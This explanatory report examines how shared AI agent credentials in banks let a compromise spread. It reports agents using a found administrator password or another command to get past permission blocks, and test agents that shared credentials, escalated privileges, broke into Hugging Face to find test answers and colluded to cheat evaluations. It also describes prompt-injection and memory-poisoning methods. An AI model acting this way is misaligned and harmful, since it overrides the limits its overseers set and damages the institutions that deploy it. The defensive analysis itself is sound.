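# Systemic cyber exposure from shared AI agent credentials in financial institutions

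## What are AI agent credentials, and why do agents in a bank share them?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is any function, program or outside service that the agent can call, such as a database search, a mailbox or a payment system. Most tools require a credential, which is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that proves an identity to a system. Several agents often share the same credential, so an intruder who takes control of one agent gains all the access the credential grants, including access that only the other agents needed.

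Banks already run agents in payments and wealth management. At least one large operator of clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of trades and guarantee that they settle, is testing them in software development. These agents do the institution's own work, unlike the personal assistants that some customers now send into their accounts using the customers' passwords. Several US banks moved to block those assistants in October 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*.

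### How an agent acts

Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* describes agents at BNY, a large US custody bank, that look for the problem when a transaction gets stuck. The following case involves a roughly similar agent, one that investigates payments. The case is fictional, but its steps are the usual ones.

A company asks its bank why a transfer to a supplier has not arrived, and an employee passes the question to the agent. The agent's program sends the language model the question, the bank's standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the inputs it takes. The model cannot connect directly to any bank system. It can only produce text, so it writes a structured request to call the "find payment" tool with a reference number.

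The program sends this request to a tool server, a service that offers tools to many agents. The usual standard for such servers is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which dates from late 2024 and specifies how agents discover and call tools. The tool server presents the credential for the payments database and requests the record. The database checks the credential, finds that it belongs to an account with permission to read payments, and returns the record. A screening filter has stopped the transfer because the supplier's name resembles one on a sanctions list.

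The tool server returns this result to the agent's program, which adds it to the text, and the model chooses again. It might next query the screening system, draft a message to the supplier's bank or, if the agent has a tool for it, release the payment. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of another tool call.

In this chain the database has no contact with the agent. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the normal arrangement under MCP, in which the tool server holds the credentials and the systems behind it check only the server's identity. Those systems cannot see which agent made the request or why. The credential's permissions therefore set the limit on what the agent can do there, regardless of its instructions. This matters most for actions that nobody can undo. If the agent wrongly releases a payment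 and it passes settlement finality, the point after which a transfer is irrevocable and unconditional, the bank cannot cancel it and has to seek the money from the recipient.

### Keys, tokens and delegation

The "payment inquiries" account in the example is a service account, an identity that belongs to software and that only programs use to log in.

A program can prove in several ways that it may use such an account. The simplest is a key for an application programming interface (API), the part of a system that other programs send requests to. An API key is a string of characters that the program includes with each request. Security people call it static because it usually works until someone cancels it. A personal access token is similar but belongs to a particular user and carries that user's access. OAuth is a newer standard in which a server issues tokens that the program uses instead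 of the underlying password. These tokens can expire quickly and cover only certain permissions.

API keys and ordinary OAuth tokens are both bearer tokens, so anyone who holds one can use it, and the receiving system cannot tell the rightful program from a thief. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, points out that coding agents tend to inherit whatever bearer secrets are on a developer's machine, and that these secrets also work from any other machine. OAuth tokens expire quickly, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one.

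In delegation, an agent acts with the permissions of a particular person. The employee logs in, and the identity system issues a token that identifies both the employee and the agent. The payments database can then apply the employee's limits, and the log records which employee the agent was acting for.

Microsoft's *Agent identity*, part of the documentation for its agent-building platform Foundry, describes how an agent gets access to another system. Before a tool call, the platform proves to Microsoft's identity service that it may act for a given template of agents, which Microsoft calls a blueprint. The identity service issues a token for the individual agent, which the platform exchanges for another token valid only for the system the agent needs to reach. That system checks the token and the agent's assigned roles before it grants access. The token also carries the user's permissions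 if the agent is working for a logged-in user; otherwise, only the agent's own roles count.

An agent can't use an employee's delegated access when no employee is logged in, and much bank work happens that way. Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026), in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, give the example of an Office 365 tool server that handles both kinds of request. When an employee asks for a summary of her unread mail, the call should run as her. When a nightly job compiles a team calendar, no human is present, so the call has to run as a service account. In a mixed case, a person makes the request but the target system accepts only a service account. The gateway they built, a single checkpoint in front of all the company's tool servers, verifies that the person may use that account before it attaches the credential. Without that check, any employee who could reach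 the agent would have the service account's powers.

### What agents have in common

"Shared" can refer to three separate things in a bank, and a bank that removes one of them may still have the other two.

Agents may share a credential. Suppose the payment-investigation agent, a fraud-alert agent and a reconciliation agent all use the "payment inquiries" account. The account must have every permission that any of the three needs, so each agent has more access than its own job requires. The database log shows one name for all three. If the bank suspects one agent and cancels the key, the other two lose access as well.

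Agents may instead have separate logins but share a tool server, or a secret store from which several servers fetch their keys. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards and gaps, notes that an agent that logs in to an MCP server can typically use every tool there, with no further check for each one. An intruder who takes over the server gets the combined permissions of all its tools.

Agents can also depend on the same service to issue their tokens. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026), by Taipale and Lainio of the Finnish financial group OP Pohjola, models services in nominally separate domains that accept tokens from one issuer. An attacker who compromises that issuer bypasses the boundaries between the domains. Microsoft's blueprints raise a smaller version of the problem. Agents created from one blueprint each have their own identity,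 but the blueprint's credential is the starting point for all their tokens.

Finally, agents may run on the same language model. They can then fail together even if they share no key or server and pass nothing to one another. Text that tricks the model in one agent is likely to work on the next, and a faulty update reaches all of them at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the Cleveland Fed and the Federal Reserve Board, treats the shared model as an exposure that a bank cannot diversify away by adding more agents. The paper's argument is mathematical, with illustrative parameters, and does not estimate how often such a failure would happen, but it explains why separate credentials alone do not make agents independent.

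### Why banks end up with shared access

Agents share credentials in large part because it saves set-up time. Kumar and colleagues, two of whom give PayPal addresses, describe a large company where a team could put up an MCP server in an afternoon. The protocol recommended OAuth but left the details to each team. Some teams required no login because the server was internal, others used a single static key for every caller, and a few built the full OAuth procedure. Within months the company had dozens of servers and no common way to specify who could call what. This is one firm's account of itself, but the incentive would be the same in any bank, because a shared key takes minutes to set up and a proper identity takes much longer.

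Platforms have also made sharing the default. In Foundry's original design, all the unpublished agents in a project used one identity. According to Microsoft's documentation, this lets administrators manage permissions in one place, keeps identities from multiplying during early experiments, and lets developers build new agents without requesting access each time. An agent got its own identity when it was published, but the old permissions did not carry over, so someone had to assign them all again. The documentation also warns administrators to treat the shared identity as having a wider blast radius, meaning that an attacker who obtained it could reach more.

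That default has since changed. According to Microsoft's *Migrate from agent applications to the new agent endpoint and publishing experience*, each new agent now receives a unique identity at creation. Older agents keep the shared one, and for now the only way to give them their own identities is to recreate them from the same definition. A bank that started using agents early may well have a number of these older ones.

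Agents also share credentials through tool servers that log in once to a database or outside service, store the authorization, and reuse it for later calls regardless of which agent makes them. This suits unattended work because nobody has to log in again, and the protocol has no standard way to identify the real caller. Huang and colleagues built a program that traces a server's code from a tool call to a sensitive operation and checks whether anything along the way ties the authorization to the caller. For stored logins, it also tests whether a call succeeds. Of 6,137 real-world MCP servers, 2,846 (46.4%) either lacked authorization or cached or reused it across calls. The figure covers servers in general, not banks' servers specifically, but it is the firmest number available because university researchers examined the code.

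Vendor connectors also store credentials, generally asking for one when a bank connects a purchased agent to another product. In *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, the identity software company Okta gives the example of Microsoft's Security Copilot. A customer who wants the assistant to read data in another security product provides a password, an API key or an OAuth secret, which Microsoft stores on its own servers. Even a careful vendor may have no better option. MCP added OAuth support in March 2025, but as the security firm Trail of Bits explains in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), not every service supports OAuth, so many tools still require a long-lived key.

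The last reason is administrative. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, argue that companies designed identity management for people. An employee has a manager, a start date and a job title that determines her access, and someone reviews that access from time to time. An agent might exist for only an afternoon. If each agent needs a ticket and a manager's signature, the developer has a strong reason to reuse an account that already has approval. The problem grows with the number of people building agents, and BNY says on its *Technology & Innovation* page that 20,000 employees are actively building them on its internal platform.

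### Where financial firms use agents

All major US banks deploy AI agents across businesses that include wealth management, payments and transactions, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (November 23, 2026). At the time, several of those banks were reducing what their agents could access.

BNY has described its approach in the most detail. InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) reported that the bank had 134 "digital employees" alongside about 48,100 human staff in February 2026. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reported that each can be a bundle of agents behind one login ID and e-mail address. This looks like a shared credential by design, since the bank presents several agents as one person to fit them into a system made for people.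 BNY limits the consequences by running several copies of each type of digital employee and placing each copy in a single team, so that none has broad access to the company's information, as a BNY executive told HR Grapevine (2025).

Clearing houses have been more cautious, at least in what they announce. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC) owns the National Securities Clearing Corporation, the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation and the depository that holds most US securities. Its subsidiaries processed transactions worth $3.7 quadrillion in 2024. On April 15, 2026, DTCC said it was piloting agents from Amazon Web Services in its software development, while moving some core clearing and settlement applications to Amazon's cloud. These agents do not settle trades, but an agent that can change or test code for a clearing system may need credentials that provide a path to that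 system.

Smaller banks are likely to get their agents from the firms that supply their core banking systems, the software that holds accounts and balances. On May 14, 2026, Fiserv (2026) launched agentOS, a platform for running agents across its core banking, payment and card-processing systems. Six financial institutions were helping to develop it, two of which had agents in beta, and Fiserv planned to make it widely available by August. The same day, Fiserv announced that it was building some of the agents with OpenAI. American Banker's *Fiserv has co-created AI agents with six banks and OpenAI* describes the other major core providers as doing much the same for their own systems.

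The evidence for FIS, a Fiserv competitor, is thinner. EIN Presswire's *A Catastrophic Gap Has Been Identified* (2026), a press release promoting a report on AI risk in banking, mentions a May 2026 partnership between FIS and Anthropic to deploy agents in banking operations. It also says that Fiserv has about 6,000 financial institutions as customers, 3,000 of which use its core systems. If even a modest share of these institutions adopt Fiserv's agents, many banks that share no credentials with one another will depend on the same platform and perhaps the same model.

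### How common static keys are

The most widely cited figures on agent credentials come from Skverer (2025), an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* found, as quoted by Ganesan, that 88% of the servers need a credential of some kind, 53% rely on a static key or personal access token, and only 8.5% use OAuth. Its publisher, Astrix, sells security for software identities and released a tool for the problem in the same post.

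These figures are less certain than they look when cited. Astrix collected 5,205 code repositories from GitHub and had a language model read each one's README file, the short guide in which a developer explains the software, but did not inspect the code. About 30% of the repositories turned out not to hold real MCP servers, which would leave around 3,600. The language model also classed 26.4% of servers as "unknown" because their READMEs mentioned credentials without a clear type. The 88% figure is the sum of static keys, OAuth and "unknown". If all the unknowns were static keys, the share using static keys would be close to 79%, and if none were, it would stay at 53%. Among servers with a known type, static keys outnumber OAuth by about six to one, and only a large error would reverse that.

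Surveys also find that agents share credentials, though companies with a commercial interest were behind these too. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals for Aembit, which sells access management for agents and paid for the work. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026) reports that 43% of organizations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under human users' identities. In another survey by the association, with the identity company Strata, 35% used shared service accounts, according to Strata. Strata also gives a figure of 44% for static API keys, but the association describes this as the share of organizations that use or plan to use them, so current use is probably lower.

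None of these figures is specific to banks. Banks may do better because they face more audits than most companies. But they also run many old systems, some of which may accept only a password or a fixed key, and an agent that uses those systems will need one.

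## How does the compromise of one agent spread to others?

An intruder who controls one agent puts other agents at risk if they depend on something the intruder can now reach, such as a login, a file or a conversation. Security specialists call this spread between systems lateral movement. Ordinary malware usually spreads by exploiting a network flaw or stealing a password. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), hostile instructions aimed at language models can also spread through connections that a company set up deliberately, including shared data stores, messaging channels and the broad permissions that agents tend to have.

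### How an intruder takes control of the first agent

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it works on as text, so a sentence inside a document can act as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. EFR's *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), a paper by a group of European banks and insurers, gives the example of an invoice with hidden instructions to delete the audit logs after processing. An agent that investigates payments reads invoices and similar documents all day, many of them from strangers. No defence is complete. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite tests in which attackers who adapted to their target got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

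Agents also run on software that the bank did not write, such as connectors and memory libraries. An attacker who corrupts one of these components exposes all the agents that load it, without having to move from one to another. In another of EFR's examples, a flaw in an open-source memory library gives access to other customers' sessions.

An intruder who steals an agent's bearer token can use it without going through the agent. According to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), a guide to a personal AI agent, such leaks take longer to notice because users rarely look at the individual requests an agent makes.

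### Shared credentials, tool servers and secret stores

Suppose hostile text takes over the reconciliation agent, one of the three agents that share the "payment inquiries" account. The agent requests sanctions-screening records from the tool server, though it has never needed them before. The server attaches the usual credential, and the database returns the records because the login is valid and the account has permission to read them.

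*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, traces the weakness to when permissions are checked. A typical system checks an account's permissions once, at login, and its designers assume that the program using the account will then stick to its purpose. But an agent's behaviour can change with the next document it reads, while its permissions stay the same.

A shared credential by itself gives an intruder the other agents' access but not control of them. The intruder can also gain control if that access includes something the other agents take instructions from, such as a tool server. Tool servers supply the tool descriptions that agents read, and Wang and Saxena point out that these descriptions can carry instructions. An intruder who can edit them can send instructions to every agent on the server, and each agent receives what looks like an ordinary list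 of tools from a server it already uses.

An agent can also connect systems that are otherwise separate. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a single agent may hold credentials for customer records, e-mail, cloud infrastructure and payment systems.

A compromised agent can reach more systems if it has access to a secret store. FINOS's *Agent-Mediated Credential Discovery and Harvesting*, an entry in a risk catalogue from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, lists secret stores, configuration files, logs and source code among the places where a manipulated agent could look for credentials. The store releases the key because the request comes from a program with permission to fetch it. Each key may then open a system that holds more keys. The entry's hypothetical banking scenarios involve trading platforms, core banking systems, the SWIFT payment-messaging network and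 regulatory reporting. It gives no figures on how often such attacks happen.

### Credentials in data that an agent may read

An agent may also come across a password in ordinary data. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), a study of the damage that agents do to databases, includes measurements of what happens after an agent finds one.

The experiment used a small fictional shop, with its records loaded into nine data systems, including PostgreSQL, MySQL and MongoDB. The agent could run statements, list what the system contained and file a report, and it had 15 turns per task. In the restricted trials it logged in with a limited identity, modelled mostly on the vendors' security advice. On most systems this identity could edit individual records but not change the structure of the data or drop whole tables. It could also read a configuration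 table that held an administrator's name and password. The main set of trials used four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Granite-4.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-4-12B.

The password was exposed to the agent in 106 of 4,032 restricted trials, and the agent used it in 24 of them. Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials where it was exposed, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. Ministral-3-8B did not use it in either of its two trials with exposure, and the password was never exposed to Granite-4.1-8B.

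None of the trials involved an intruder. In 18 of the 24, the task was to add a currency field to the shop's orders. The database rejected the change because the agent's restricted identity lacked permission. The agent then searched the tables, found the administrator's login and used it to make the change. Two of the other trials ended in permanent data loss. The databases worked as designed in every trial, rejecting the restricted identity and accepting a genuine administrator password.

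The team made these counts after seeing the first results. Their preregistered test used a single task, removing an old log that the restricted identity could not delete, and in 288 trials the agents never saw the password. In 127 of those trials, the agent instead tried to log in under an identity it had guessed, such as "admin" or "root", and every attempt failed.

It is unclear how far this result applies to banks. Kaya and colleagues ran compressed copies of four small models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, on one laptop. They tested no frontier models and make no claims about models in general. A larger model may be more likely to treat someone else's password as off limits. It would also navigate a database more easily, which matters because the small models completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks on three of the nine systems. The experiment shows that an agent can use someone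 else's credentials without being told to, as a coding agent also did at a real company in April 2026. However, the rate of 24 in 106 does not indicate how often a bank's agent would do so.

### Delegated authority

Delegation does not stop an agent from following hostile instructions in the text it reads. The target system receives a genuine token naming a real employee, who may well have the right to do what the agent is asking. If that employee can release payments, any hostile text that reaches the agent during the session could cause it to release them.

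Authority also passes between agents. Companies often arrange agents in teams, where an orchestrator divides the work among sub-agents. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), sub-agents follow the orchestrator's instructions without independently verifying them, and a compromised sub-agent can use its trusted position to pass instructions to the orchestrator or to other sub-agents.

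People can also claim authority they do not have. In a test from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone who was not the agent's owner changed their display name on the chat service Discord to the owner's name and opened a new private channel. From that channel, the agent had no access to the earlier conversation or to the suspicions it had recorded there. With only the display name as evidence of identity, it accepted the name and began preparing to shut down the system.

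### Shared memory and knowledge stores

Agents often leave notes for one another in a shared store. Suppose a compromised agent falsely writes in a case file that an analyst has cleared a sanctions alert. The store checks only whether the payment agent may read the file, so the payment agent later reads the note through its usual tool and releases the payment.

In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) carried out an attack of this type on a production knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as items and the links between them. The graph held about 42 million items describing software code, and AI agents queried it over MCP. The tools all shared one database session with no separate permissions for each user, so anyone who could log in could also write to the graph.

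The team added three false records that described a chain of functions in the code, including a nonexistent safety check against SQL injection, an attack in which text that an outsider enters runs as a database command. When an agent looked up this part of the code before the change, it correctly answered that it could not confirm any protection. Afterwards, it answered that the risk appeared to be under control.

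The team then gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a tool that returned the false records and asked each model 30 times whether the code was protected. One run timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in the other 269. Six of those answers, all from Claude Sonnet 4.6, included caveats, and excluding them lowers that model's acceptance rate to 80%. The same test with a live poisoned graph gave consistent results.

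Acceptance depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the team asked for a general analysis of the code's security, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also depended on the quality of the forgery. No model accepted records with suspicious names, and 15% to 32% of answers accepted moderately convincing ones.

GPT-5.1 always accepted the false records when they came from a tool and never when they arrived as text in the user's message. This difference helps explain why these checks pass. The models seem to judge whether a tool's answer is plausible, but they cannot tell who wrote the underlying record. None of the nine models is among today's strongest, and the subject was software, not payments. Still, many questions in payment work take a yes or no answer ("has someone cleared this alert?"), the form that produced the high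 figures.

### One agent persuading another

A compromised agent can also get another agent to act for it by sending a request with a reason that makes it look authorised. Nagaraj and Lee stress that this second agent has no technical fault and acts with its own legitimate permissions. The target system receives a request from the right agent, with the right credential, for an action within that agent's job.

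According to Nagaraj and Lee, the controls that target this route include marking which text comes from the agent's principal and which from another agent, and preventing a request between agents from carrying the principal's authority. Network segmentation and careful handling of credentials do not target it. Nagaraj and Lee add that different departments usually run the two sets of controls, though this is their observation about how companies work and does not follow from their model.

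Their evidence that agents are easy to sway is indirect. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which trading agents received a signal with its colours swapped, so that red meant good news and green meant bad. About a quarter of all decisions became outright errors, even though the text still stated the probabilities in full. This shows that presentation can override content, but no agent in the experiment was trying to persuade another.

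Wang and Saxena describe a simulation in which a single doctored image, placed in one agent's memory, spread through pairwise chats to almost all of a population of up to one million agents. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, work of this kind shows that an attacker needs no access to the channels between agents, because each compromised agent passes the payload on through its normal interface. Verifying which agent sent a message is therefore not enough to establish that the message is safe.

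Using different models may protect less against pretexts than against technical exploits, which often fail on software other than their target. A pretext targets the agent's task, and Nagaraj and Lee see no reason to expect it to transfer poorly between models, though they leave that question to experiments.

### Six channels between trading agents

A compromise can also spread between agents without using anything the bank would think of as access. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents, and the released code of seven, and identified six channels through which one agent can affect others. The counts below describe these research designs, which may differ from the systems banks run.

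| Channel | How harm passes | In the designs reviewed | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared inputs | One false item reaches many agents at once | 14 of 15 read news | Check where items come from and confirm them elsewhere |
| Shared models | One weakness works on every agent with the same model | 12 of 15 use the GPT-4 family | Different models, and limits outside the model |
| Messages between agents | Each receiver follows the hostile text and passes it on | 10 of 15 pass free text between roles | Treat messages as data and limit how many agents one can reach |
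| Shared environment | Agents read what other agents change, such as prices | All 15 read price history | Circuit breakers, which pause activity |
| Shared memory and tools | Many agents or sessions read the same long-lived store | 4 of 7 code releases store entries without validation | Checks before anything enters the store |
| Human relays | People copy one agent's output to where others read it | All 15 produce written reasons | A duty to verify, and labels on generated text |

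Separate credentials for each agent would do little to prevent most of these kinds of spread. The clearest example is spread through market prices. If a compromised agent sells heavily, the price falls, and other agents may sell too, which is a correct response to the information they have. A bank cannot stop this by finding and isolating compromised agents, because the agents that respond are not compromised.

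According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), when an organisation's agents interact with another firm's agents, an error or compromise can enter its own network of agents by a route the organisation can neither see nor control.

### Finding the agent and cutting it off

Suppose the bank notices that the "payment inquiries" account is reading records of customers who have no open inquiry. The database log doesn't show which of the three agents that share it is responsible. Kurtz and Krawiecka attribute this to the credential itself, because an agent that relies on a shared secret cannot prove its origin to the system it calls. Investigators then have to trace the activity through the transcripts of all three agents, and through the tool server's logs if those record the caller.

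Agents' own reports are of limited use for tracing damage. In the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, about 20% of the 739 trials in the main set that caused damage ended without a usable account of it, mostly because the agent ran out of turns before it reported. When an agent has logged in with an administrator's password, the database log is also misleading, because it would list the administrator as the user. The shared knowledge graph that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attacked also kept no record of where each entry came from, which would make it hard to know which entries to remove.

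The bank must then decide whether to cancel the key. Cancelling it stops all three agents and cuts off fraud alerts when the bank particularly needs them. Waiting leaves the intruder inside while payments become final. Issuing a new key does not solve the problem, because the bank does not know which agent is compromised and would have to give the new key to all three. FINOS also lists the possibility that a compromised agent watches for changed credentials and collects the new ones.

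Cancelling a key does not undo what the intruder did with it. Kaya and colleagues found that restoring a MySQL or MariaDB database from backup left in place an administrator account that an earlier mistake had created, although PostgreSQL's method of recovery removed it. In experiments in *INFA-Guard* (2026), agents that had absorbed hostile instructions went on spreading harmful content themselves, and a group of agents could fail even after defenders had found and repaired the original attackers.

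The problem is harder across firms, and Wang and Saxena list it as open. Nobody has a settled way to establish which agent acted for whom, or to revoke an agent's authority at every service it uses within the time a market cascade takes.

### Is this a new problem?

One side of the debate regards agents as the newest kind of software identity, a category that companies have long managed badly. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), service accounts, keys and other software identities outnumber people many times over. Companies create them outside the process that handles joiners and leavers, embed them in code, give them standing permissions and never review them. A forgotten service account that can read a customer database gives permanent, unmonitored access to personal data, whether or not an agent ever uses it. The remedies are the same for agents and other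 software identities: an identity for each program, credentials that expire in minutes, permissions limited to each task and regular reviews. Much of the technology already exists. According to *AI Identity*, SPIFFE, a standard for software identities, lets two programs verify each other without a shared secret.

The experiments give good support to the view that security measures available twenty years ago can limit the spread of a compromise. All 127 trials with guessed logins ended in refusal. The 24 uses of the administrator's password were possible only because the agent could read the table that contained it. Read-only access to the knowledge graph removed the direct route for the attack.

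Critics of ordinary identity management argue that it assumes a program will keep behaving as it has. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent with permission to read e-mail, which could summarise meeting notes or, after an injected instruction, collect password-reset links. They also prove that no general procedure can decide in advance whether an arbitrary agent will violate its permissions. The same is true of arbitrary conventional programs, which banks have run under service accounts for decades, so the proof is a weaker objection than it sounds. In practice, though, a bank can review a conventional program's code before using it, and processing a customer's invoice does not normally change that code. Instructions hidden in an invoice can change what an agent does after the bank has reviewed it.

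The best evidence for this view comes from the same database experiment. In one task, the agent summarised customer support notes, one of which contained an instruction for automated assistants to delete every cancelled order. Agents that read the note followed the instruction in 35% to 48% of trials on the four SQL database systems. Restricted permissions barely helped because they still allowed agents to delete individual records, as application accounts often must. On PostgreSQL, original records were lost in 21 of 432 trials with full permissions and 21 of 432 with restricted permissions.

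The agents did not always stop when the database blocked a command, whereas a conventional overnight job would have logged an error. In a task about freeing disk space, after the database blocked an attempt to empty or drop a table in one step, the agent deleted rows from it with a different command in 6 of 36 comparable trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

EFR takes a position between the two, that many security principles remain valid but the controls need adapting. Whether ordinary identity management is enough for a given agent depends on whether the agent could do serious harm with only the permissions its job requires. Identity management would prevent harm that requires extra access, such as a shared account or a stray password, and much of the exposure from shared credentials is of this kind. But an agent whose job is to release payments already has the access it needs to release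 the wrong one. Giving that agent its own credential would help the bank identify it and shut it off, but the payment might already be final.

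## Has it happened?

No bank or clearing house has publicly reported an intruder moving from one of its AI agents to others, or to another institution, through a credential the agents shared. In November 2026, industry sources told Reuters that no bank had yet had an incident like those at technology firms that summer (*US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, Reuters story in the Hindustan Times). In September, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators had reported no material impact on the financial sector from AI-assisted hacking, according to eWeek's *Fed Warns AI Can Chain Cyber Exploits* (2026). Nothing published since, up to early December, appears to contradict either account.

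Reuters' unnamed sources were talking only about test models that broke out of their safeguards, and "no material impact" does not rule out small incidents. Most of the individual steps in such a spread have already happened elsewhere, at AI and software companies, at a vendor of sales software and in Brazil's payment system.

### OpenAI's test agents, May to July 2026

*Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an intruder entered part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intruder took cloud and cluster credentials and moved through several internal clusters (groups of machines that run programs together) over a weekend. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a set of its own models, whose hacking skills it had been testing with some safeguards switched off. Nobody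 had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and they went there to look for the test's solutions.

OpenAI had given many research agents the same login to an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents began leaving notes for one another on that service in May. They did not need to break in because the login already let them write files there. In late June, agents used the same login and a flaw in the service to gain administrator rights.

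The notes made any credential one agent found available to the rest. On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access to the platform, and posted them for the others. The next day agents obtained a credential for Hugging Face's production systems and shared it the same way, and a separate test run then used it. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, which draws on an independent review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

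In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters. By July 13 they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for its private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13. The company found no tampering with its public models or datasets. The agents also used publicly exposed credentials to enter one account at each of four other services. They only read data in two of the four.

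For a bank, the more worrying part is how long OpenAI took to stop it. On June 27 its staff traced suspicious network activity to the test and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the service crashed on July 4, OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and removed the shared login from new work. Testing resumed on July 7, and the next day agents found another way to leave notes, using folder names. On July 19 agents running a different model recovered signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the service's storage, and used it to make themselves administrators again. They then obtained tokens for OpenAI's secrets-management service. Revoking the shared credential was not enough because the agents still shared the service and whatever earlier agents had left on it.

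This is the closest known case to the feared spread, but it involved no outside attacker. The models had also been asked to break into systems, a task no bank would give its payment agents, and OpenAI had never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. The case is therefore poor evidence of how likely such an event is at a bank, but better evidence of how quickly one stolen credential can spread among agents that can write to a shared location.

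### Hijacked coding agents

Outsiders have taken control of agents in software development. Ganesan lists five incidents from 2025 and 2026 that involved coding agents or developers' credentials. In one, a hostile bug report in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A single token gave access to every repository the user could reach. In another, the title of a proposed code change hijacked several coding agents, which then leaked secrets from the environment they ran in.

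An attack has also spread from one victim to the next. The Shai-Hulud worm, a self-copying program, stole the tokens that developers use to publish software, then used them to insert itself into packages those developers maintained. It did not need to control an AI agent to do this. In a related theft, malicious versions of a software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by running AI tools already installed there to search for secrets.

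Ganesan chose these incidents to illustrate different failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur. None took place at a bank, but banks write a great deal of software, and DTCC is piloting its agents in software development.

### The Drift tokens, August 2025

The theft of access tokens from Drift shows how a compromise at one company can spread to hundreds of others. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let Drift connect to each customer's other systems, most often Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. The Record (2025), citing Salesloft's published findings, reported that an intruder had access to a Salesloft code account from March to June 2025 and later took the customers' tokens from Drift's cloud environment.

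From August 8 until at least August 18, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The intruder also used some of the tokens to access e-mail in a very small number of Google accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the tokens on August 20. The theft affected up to 700 customers, according to CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations*.

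Each of these customers had its own token, but a single vendor held them all, so they still shared the risk. Short expiry times may not have helped much either. Salesloft had to revoke refresh tokens as well as access tokens, and a refresh token lets its holder obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire.

The permissions on each token limited the damage. In Google's e-mail service, for example, the intruder could reach only the accounts that customers had set up to work with Drift. But the intruder also searched the exported records for more credentials, including passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for the data-storage company Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues judged that collecting credentials was the main purpose of the theft. A cascade would continue in this way, with records from one system supplying the logins for the next.

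The intruder did not need to manipulate the chat agent. A vendor of conventional software that stored its customers' tokens in one place would have been exposed in the same way. The theft did not reach payments. It matters to banks because many of them may soon buy agents from the same few core banking suppliers, and any supplier that stores its clients' credentials centrally would be exposed to the same kind of theft as Drift.

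### The C&M Software theft, June and July 2025

Thieves have stolen money from several financial institutions through a shared connection, though no AI agent was involved. C&M Software connects Brazilian banks and financial technology firms to the central bank's payment infrastructure, including the instant payment system Pix. In the early hours of June 30, 2025, an intruder entered C&M's systems, apparently with its clients' leaked credentials, and withdrew money from the reserve accounts of at least six institutions. Institutions hold these accounts at the central bank to settle payments with one another. Estimates of the loss range from US$72 million to US$550 million, according to an incident report on the blog of LACNIC (2025), the internet registry for Latin America.

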